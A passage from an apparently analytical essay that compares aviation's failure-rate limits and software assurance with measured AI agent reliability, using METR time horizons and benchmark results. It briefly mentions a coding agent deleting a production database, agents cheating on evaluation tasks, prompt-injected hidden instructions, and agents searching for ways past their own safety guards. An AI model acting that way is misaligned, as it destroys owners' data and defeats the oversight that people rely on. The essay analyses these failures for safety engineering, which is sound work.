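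The computer scientist John Rushby gives a second explanation, based on fleet size, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). In his example, 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition then allows about one catastrophe in the life of the fleet.

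Manufacturers now build some aircraft types by the thousand. A fleet of 5,000 would fly about 500 million hours in total. If the design had 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each occurring once per billion flight hours, the fleet would have about 50 catastrophes. The FAA has still kept the limit because aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service. Other rules that designers follow explain much of that safety record.

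### Severity and permitted probability

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effects. The last column of the table shows how many times a condition would occur in 10 million flight hours at exactly its maximum allowed rate.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted probability per flight hour | Occurrences in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
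| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | 10,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |

These limits are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition, because component failure data are rarely precise enough to support a finer distinction.

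The hourly figures are also averages. Manufacturers normally calculate the probability of a condition on a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. If a failure occurs on one landing in 200 million, its probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on two-hour flights but only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ on ten-hour flights. An agent's hourly failure rate would fall in the same way if its owner counted the hours it spends waiting for replies, but its failure rate per task would stay the same.

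### Limits on the use of the number

Designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and make sure the failure isn't catastrophic. A part that fails once in a trillion hours still needs a backup if the aircraft can't fly without it. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen.

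The rule treats a group of failures as a single failure unless designers can show that the failures are independent. If two flight computers each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. That calculation does not apply if both run the same faulty program, because the fault can make them fail together.

The number also covers only "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as components with known failure rates. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot errors, and its definition of external events leaves out sabotage. The agency relies on careful development to prevent mistakes in requirements, design and software. Most agent failures would be excluded for one of these reasons, since a wrong action resembles a pilot's error or a design mistake, and an attacker's hidden instructions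 resemble sabotage.

Even for hardware, the FAA considers a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence, and rejects it if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Under this rule, a company that calculated a 10⁻⁹ probability of its coding agent deleting a production database would have to explain why the agent couldn't do what Replit's did.

Finally, the FAA states that its probability values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. Engineers use them to judge designs.

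### Assurance levels for software

Aviation regulators set no failure rate for software. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states for that. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous the process has to be.

For software, the usual guideline is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012. It has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software with no effect on safety. According to Rushby, DO-178B had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Level A had only one more objective than Level B, although the permitted probability of a catastrophic condition (Level A) is 100 times lower than that of a hazardous one (Level B).

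Three of the demands at Level A matter most for a comparison with agents:

- **Traceability:** developers must be able to follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and follow the code back to a requirement.
- **Structural coverage:** tests must exercise the program's decisions thoroughly.
- **Independence:** people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks.

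The coverage rule has the name modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take a program that allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are spinning or the pilot has pressed an override. Four tests are enough:

| On the ground | Wheels spinning | Override pressed | Reverse thrust |
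|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

The first two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, the first and third only in whether the wheels are spinning, and the last two only in the override. Testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. If some code remains untested, either the requirements lack detail or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

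All this work concerns correctness, so it isn't obvious why more of it should justify a lower failure rate. Rushby describes an answer that Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood developed. Very careful development makes it more likely that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The overall probability of failure is then

P(failure) = P(software is imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

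If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and a flawed program would fail once in a million hours, the combined probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The chance of a flaw is a judgment, since nobody can measure it for a single program.

This argument doesn't help an agent that has already made a dangerous mistake. The agent's probability of imperfection is 1, so its developers must show that the failure rate itself is low enough.

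Rushby wrote that, as of 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. He credited sound rules, but also thorough accident investigations, experienced manufacturers and slow change, with 10 or 20 years between generations of aircraft. Language model developers release new models every few months, so they have much less time to learn from each one.

Correct code can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software was following its design when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. Congress passed an aircraft certification law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 circular follows it by emphasizing clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

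### What a trained model cannot meet

Traceability is the hardest demand for a trained model to meet. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the line that blocks reverse thrust in the air. A neural network's behavior comes from training data and a very large number of parameters, and no single parameter implements a given requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier report on neural networks in aviation, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

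Developers could technically achieve structural coverage of the code that runs a language model with a small set of tests, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers and contains few decisions. But the tests would reveal almost nothing about what the model does in an emergency, because its behavior depends on its parameters.

Independence is possible because a separate team can test a model and review its training data, but that team would have no detailed design to compare with the requirements.

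*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another mismatch, between machine learning, in which developers repeatedly adjust data and models, and aviation's fixed sequence of documented development stages. It cites a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property), monitoring during operation and limits on the system's design each met only some of the objectives.

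Regulators accept that they need new methods. The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

### Rules for machine learning in late 2026

In proposals written for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 systems process information in the background, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human involvement. An agent that carries out tasks while a person watches would be at Level 2, and one that works unattended would be at Level 3.

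In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, covering supervised learning (from labeled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns without labels). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency left generative AI for later, along with reinforcement learning (training by reward), hybrid systems and systems that reason from explicitly encoded knowledge. The proposal therefore doesn't cover language-model agents.

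A draft concept paper from June 2026 goes further. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The paper is guidance for later rules, not a rule itself, and the comment period ended on August 12. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports three points that matter for agents:

- The draft excludes artificial general intelligence, which it places beyond what anyone can certify at present.
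- It allows ready-made models such as language models only under strict limits on how critical their function may be.
- It replaces traceability with a description of the conditions the AI must handle. Developers then show that the AI works within those conditions.

The draft also proposes letting AI systems that make flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless their failure could be catastrophic.

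EASA planned a second formal proposal for 2026 to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving in that direction. Industry groups are also writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which they plan to publish at the end of 2026 (ELISA, 2026). The standard builds on DO-178C and has two phases, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). Developers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the aircraft's hardware. Regulators will probably accept compliance with the standard as compliance with their own rules.

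The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 roadmap has no timetable, as Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. The agency prefers to start from specific uses, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

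The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that adaptation may weaken a system's original safety profile. An agent with fixed parameters that saves notes between tasks doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its behavior can change as the notes accumulate.

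### The same division for an agent

An agent's owner can repeat the Concorde calculation with a different starting point. Consider a hosting company whose agent manages customers' databases and does a million tasks a year. The company can tolerate one severe loss in ten years, where a severe loss means that a customer permanently loses its data or an outsider obtains them. For the whole deployment, the limit is

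0.1 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷ severe losses per task

If engineers divide the total limit equally among 20 failure conditions, the limit for each is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per task, or one in 200 million. If each task takes the agent six minutes, that equals 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of running time.

The limit depends on how many tasks the agent does. If it did 100 million tasks a year and the company still accepted only one severe loss per decade, each condition could occur at most once in 20 billion tasks. Aviation's limit stays the same when airlines fly more.

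The agent itself may make mistakes more often than this if something else prevents the harm. The table gives three of the 20 conditions, with invented figures for the other protections.

| Failure condition | Other protection | Permitted rate of the agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a customer's data and nobody can restore them | Backups, which fail in 1 of 1,000 restorations | 1 in 200,000 tasks |
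| The agent gives an outsider access to a database | A check that catches 99% of wrong permissions before anyone uses them | 1 in 2 million tasks |
| The agent emails a customer's data to an outsider | None | 1 in 200 million tasks |

The backup makes the first limit 1,000 times easier to meet than the third, but that holds only if the agent's mistake and the backup's failure are independent. If the agent can also delete backups, one mistaken command could destroy both copies, and aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures would forbid the design. The company should remove the agent's access to backups before estimating any probabilities.

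The third condition also breaks the single-failure rule, because nobody can recall the email. The company could remove the email tool, limit it to approved addresses or require a person to approve each message. This may take less work than trying to show that the agent makes the mistake only once in 200 million tasks.

### Why the list is hard to close

Dividing the risk works only if the list of failure conditions is nearly complete. Aircraft engineers build the list by asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems stopped or went wrong. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its failures fall into three kinds: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

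A general-purpose agent has no such short list, because its function is whatever the user asks for. The same agent may repair a database and then write to a customer. An agent with 30 tools could combine them in 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and some combinations are dangerous even when each tool is harmless alone. For example, an agent that can both read private files and post to a public website could leak those files. If one of the tools can run any program the agent writes, nobody can list everything the agent might do.

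A condition missing from the list can add more risk than all the listed ones combined. Suppose all 20 of the hosting company's conditions just meet their limits, for a total of 10⁻⁷ per task. If engineers have overlooked a condition that occurs once in a million tasks, the true total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 11 times the overall limit. Giving each listed condition a smaller share of the risk wouldn't solve this, because the overlooked condition would still have no limit.

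The list also goes out of date. A new tool, customer or model can add failure conditions even if the rest of the system stays the same. The FAA requires manufacturers to at least review the existing safety assessment after any modification to an aircraft. An agent's owner would need to do the same, perhaps every few weeks.

Engineers can keep the list of possible failures manageable by restricting what the agent can do. If an agent can only approve a refund, reject it or pass it to a person, its possible failures are a wrong approval, a wrong rejection, an unnecessary referral and no answer, however complex the model is. Listing harms instead of the agent's mistakes also helps. An agent could destroy a database in many ways, but a protected backup allows recovery from nearly all of them.

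### Borrowing 10⁻⁹ as a risk threshold for AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for AI and contrasts aviation with AI regulation, which lacks verifiable risk thresholds. It calls DO-178 a cornerstone of aviation safety and gives the example of flight control, which must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

DO-178 and the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours are separate parts of the aviation system. DO-178 sets objectives for developing software, while the limit applies to failure conditions of the aircraft and mainly concerns hardware. Airliners' good safety record is therefore not evidence that anyone has shown a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for software. Whether testing could show such a rate for an agent is a separate question.

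Agents and aircraft also differ in how many hours they operate. A million copies of an agent running at once would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour would allow each failure condition to cause an average of one catastrophe in that time. With 100 such conditions, there could be one every ten hours. The size of an aircraft also limits the harm from one crash, so AI systems that could do more harm would need a lower limit.

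Cox (2024), in *AI-DAL*, applies aviation's assurance levels, rather than its numerical failure target, to the security of AI systems. This is closer to how regulators treat software, but Cox concedes that fixed requirements at the design stage may hinder the repeated revisions typical of AI development.

The 10⁻⁹ figure is a poor target for agents. It comes from the accident rate of 1960s aircraft and an assumed number of failure conditions, and it leaves out the kinds of mistakes agents make. The apportionment method is useful for an agent with few permissions, because its owner can list the possible harms and set a limit for each. For a general-purpose agent, the list is too incomplete for the limits to mean much. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic applies to both kinds of agent, and an owner can follow it without knowing any failure rate.

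## Where measured agents stand on these scales

Researchers measure agents mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. The failure rates are far higher than the engineering targets allow. Early in 2026, one of the strongest models available failed on about half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours. On tasks that take a person up to four minutes, it failed 2% of the time, twice the 1% that two nines allows.

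### Success on repeated runs

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a benchmark of customer-service work that reports pass^k. Khanal and colleagues cite its 2024 result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single run but had only a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so neither percentage describes a customer-service agent of late 2026.

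In their own study, published in April 2026, Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The table gives the single-run success rates of five models with the simpler harness, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
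|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air scored highest of the ten models on the shortest tasks but 28 percentage points lower on the longest, so the best model on short tasks may not be the best on long ones. DeepSeek V3's single-run success rate on the longest tasks implies that its chance of three successes in a row is between 51%, if all the tasks are equally hard for it, and 80%, if it always succeeds on some and always fails on the rest.

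Khanal and colleagues overstate the evidence for their conclusion that reliability falls faster than the formula for independent steps predicts. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as a short one. On that assumption, the formula predicts 33.0% for Qwen3 30B, and the measured rate was only 22.2%. But the same calculation for all ten models shows that eight did better than predicted on those tasks.

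The kind of work mattered more than its length. On a score that gives partial credit, the coding average fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing average barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for coding tasks of the same length. Letting the agents keep notes on what they had found improved no model's score on long tasks and lowered some.

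### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

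METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR normally runs an agent six to eight times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results. The table gives some of the resulting 50% horizons and the date METR first listed each model.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
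|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributes its width to a benchmark that models had nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

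METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, but the models still did worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

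The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than any one model's horizon.

### From 50% to 99.9%

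A 50% horizon is of little use to an owner who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time. In principle, METR's curve gives the horizon for any level of success. METR models the probability of success on a task of length *t* as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β (beta) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at success level *p*:

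t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. Anyone who knows a model's 50% and 80% horizons can therefore work out β:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizons on METR's older set of tasks were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These values give β = 1.386 / ln(137/25), or about 0.815. At 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) minutes, or about half a minute.

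The table repeats the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, and the middle column is based on an assumed value of 65 minutes. The last column is based on an experiment in which METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The figures for 90% and above are extrapolations.

| Success level | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 with no failures under 15 minutes |
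|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 65 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 16 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 15 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 18 seconds |

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon five times as long as GPT-5's, but its extrapolated 99% horizon is half as long. A few failures on very easy tasks cause most of this by making the fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimate at 50% and lowers it at high success levels. Without those failures, the 99% horizon is about 15 times longer.

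METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on any broken tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success levels to do the same.

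Opus 4.6 had a measured success rate of 98% on the 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. This is roughly consistent with the fitted curve, which reaches 98% at about 50 seconds. But a single broken task among the 82 would add 1.2 percentage points to the failure rate, more than the 1 point that a 99% success level allows.

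The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, splitting a half-hour task into two-minute pieces gives an agent pieces that are hardly any easier than the whole task, and the formula overstates how much shorter tasks help in that range.

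### Success rates on real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Real work often lacks both, and agents do worse on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

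Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's benchmark. The extrapolation gives the best model on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9.

The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a different index of AI capability, not a METR measurement, so the exact ratios mean little. But 12 minutes is also far below the 65 minutes that Opus 4.6, an older model, reached on METR's tasks. Critics of Naam's comparison objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would lower success at every task length, and an owner would need to exclude them before attributing the remaining failures to the agent.

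### The results in engineering units

The table converts these results to the earlier scales. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so it can be fractional. For DPMO, each task is one opportunity. The last column assumes a constant failure rate and measures time in hours of human work.

| Agent and date | Task length for a person | Success | Nines | DPMO | Failures per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
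| GPT-4o, all of eight runs, 2024 | Minutes | 25% | 0.1 | 750,000 | Not known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 minutes | 80% | 0.7 | 200,000 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 50% | 0.3 | 500,000 | 0.30 |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Up to 4 minutes | 98% | 1.7 | 20,000 | At least 0.30 |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 65 minutes | 80% | 0.7 | 200,000 | 0.21 |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 12 hours | 50% | 0.3 | 500,000 | 0.06 |
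| DeepSeek V3, April 2026 | 2 hours or more | 79.8% | 0.7 | 202,000 | At most 0.11 |
| OpenAI's research agents, November 2026 | 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 0.3 | 540,000 | About 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About 40 hours | 50% | 0.3 | 500,000 | 0.02 |

In the GPT-6 Astra row, the reported work week is interpreted as a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The GPT-4o figure is for eight consecutive successes, so it isn't comparable with the single-run figures.

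The same agent has a lower hourly failure rate on longer tasks. Opus 4.6's measured success rate was 80% on 65-minute tasks and 50% on twelve-hour tasks, which works out to about 0.21 and 0.06 failures per human-hour. If its failure rate were constant, it would complete only about 8% of the twelve-hour tasks. An agent's hourly failure rate therefore needs to be stated with the task length.

The lower rate doesn't apply to a long series of short tasks. METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. At a 20% failure rate per problem, the agent would fail on about 200 of them, however long its time horizon is.

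### Eight orders of magnitude

The best models of 2026 fail roughly 10% of the tasks on METR's benchmark that take a person an hour. An agent that fails 10% of them has a failure rate of 0.105, or about 10⁻¹, per human-hour. Aviation's limit for each catastrophic failure condition is 100 million times lower, at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The agent would have to fail 100 times less often to meet a 99.9% objective and about 30,000 times less often to reach 3.4 DPMO, counting each task as one opportunity.

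Most failed tasks are not catastrophes, so the gap of eight orders of magnitude compares an ordinary mistake with the loss of an aircraft. If one failure in 10,000 is severe, the agent has about 10⁻⁵ severe failures per hour and the gap shrinks to four orders. This comparison is fairer, but it depends entirely on the assumed share of severe failures. If that share were one in 100, the gap would be six orders. METR scores each run only as a pass or a fail, so its data can't be used to calculate that share, and an owner would have to estimate it from the agent's work.

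If the hours are the agent's own running time and it works ten times as fast as a person, each gap grows tenfold. Even with the more favorable figure, a company whose agents did 10,000 one-hour tasks a day would have a severe failure about every ten days.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, expects such gaps to close slowly. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reliability improves in a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled a perfect ride in a Waymo self-driving car around 2014, many years before the technology reached the public. He estimated that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

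METR's data allow a rough test of this claim. In METR's model, the odds of failure on a task of fixed length are (t/h)^β. If β stays the same, a tenfold fall in those odds always requires the same proportional growth in the 50% horizon. METR's analysis found that a single β for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate one for each. With β = 0.8, close to GPT-5's value, successive models would have these failure rates on a one-hour task:

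| Model | Date | Estimated failure rate on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 5% |

The failure rate fell tenfold in 19 months, which adds one nine of reliability. These rates are estimates from the curve, and if the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate could be between 3% and 9%. Opus 4.6's failure rate would be about 19% if estimated from its own, shallower curve.

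If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the next nine, which cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.5%, would take about 15 months. Steady exponential growth in horizons adds a constant number of nines per year, which fits Karpathy's description. The pace is faster than at Tesla, where each nine took 20 to 30 months.

Even if each nine takes the same time to reach, later nines cost more if developers spend more on each generation of models. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time still corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

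Patel questioned the comparison with cars, arguing that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide with almost no extra work. Karpathy only partly agreed, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers need to fill. He accepted a second objection, that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. He also thought some software needs as many nines as driving does, since one mistake in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people.

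Some nines can come from outside the model. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel applies Karpathy's idea to a ten-step workflow that a company runs ten times a day. The workflow fails about once a day if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about once in 100 days if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. To reach the higher rate, Mungel recommends fixed sequences of steps, automatic checks on every output, and human approval for risky actions. A company can add these without a better model, so counting nines per model generation may understate how fast a whole system can improve.

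### Whether falling error rates will close the gap

On an optimistic reading, an owner who needs a more reliable agent only has to wait. Each new model lowers the failure rate of an agent that does the same one-hour job every day, and progress has been faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks she called her forecast much too conservative, and by November GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a work week.

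Extending the trend from GPT-6 Astra, with β still at 0.8, gives the following dates for a one-hour task:

| Target | Permitted failure rate | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Three nines | 10⁻³ per task | About the end of 2028 |
| Four nines | 10⁻⁴ per task | Spring 2030 |
| Six Sigma, one opportunity per task | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per task | Early 2032 |
| Aviation's number | 10⁻⁹ per hour | Mid-2036 |

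The model stops making sense in the later rows. To fail on only one in a billion one-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 90 million years of full-time work, and no task is that long. The first row is less far-fetched, but it already requires a horizon of nearly three years of work.

These dates also assume that failures on easy tasks keep falling without limit. Opus 4.6 still failed on about 2% of the shortest tasks, even though it could finish half of those that take a person twelve hours. METR tried an alternative curve that caps an agent's success rate at 99.5%, however easy the task, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. Under that cap, an agent could never reach three nines (99.9%), whereas the standard curve allows any number of nines given a long enough horizon. METR has too few tasks to distinguish the curves, and the difference between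 them matters far more for high reliability than the next doubling of the 50% horizon.

Owners may also give better agents harder work. If a company moves its agents from one-hour tasks to week-long projects as soon as they can finish half of the projects, its failure rate will still be 50%. To get more nines of reliability, an owner has to keep the agent on work it already does well.

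## How agent failures differ from the failures the targets assume

Engineers use past failure rates to predict future ones. That works for a batch of valves because each valve has about the same chance of sticking, the chance stays roughly constant during normal service, and next year's valves have the same design. Agents violate each of these assumptions to some degree. They also violate the assumption, which engineers rarely need to state, that a machine won't search for a way past its own safety guard.

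### Uneven success across tasks

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

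GPT-5's six runs either all succeeded or all failed on two-thirds of tasks. If it had had an even chance of success on every task, this would have happened on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, while a model in which runs are independent and success depends only on the AI system and the task's length predicts about 60%.

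An agent's average failure rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks its owner gives it. If all the tasks resemble the first third of METR's, the owner may see no failures, while another owner with different tasks sees only failures. Taking tasks away from an agent can also raise its success rate more than improving the agent would. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, removing the tasks it always fails raises its success rate from 50% to 75%.

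When an agent always fails a task, the failure resembles a systematic failure in ordinary software, because it recurs whenever the same conditions do. But six successes in six attempts don't show that an agent always succeeds at a task. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 53% chance of succeeding all six times.

### The half-life model

Engineers call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

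S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine divides the horizon by ten.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

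Later models fit worse. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and almost four hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the measured values were 25 minutes and a little over an hour. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

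S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

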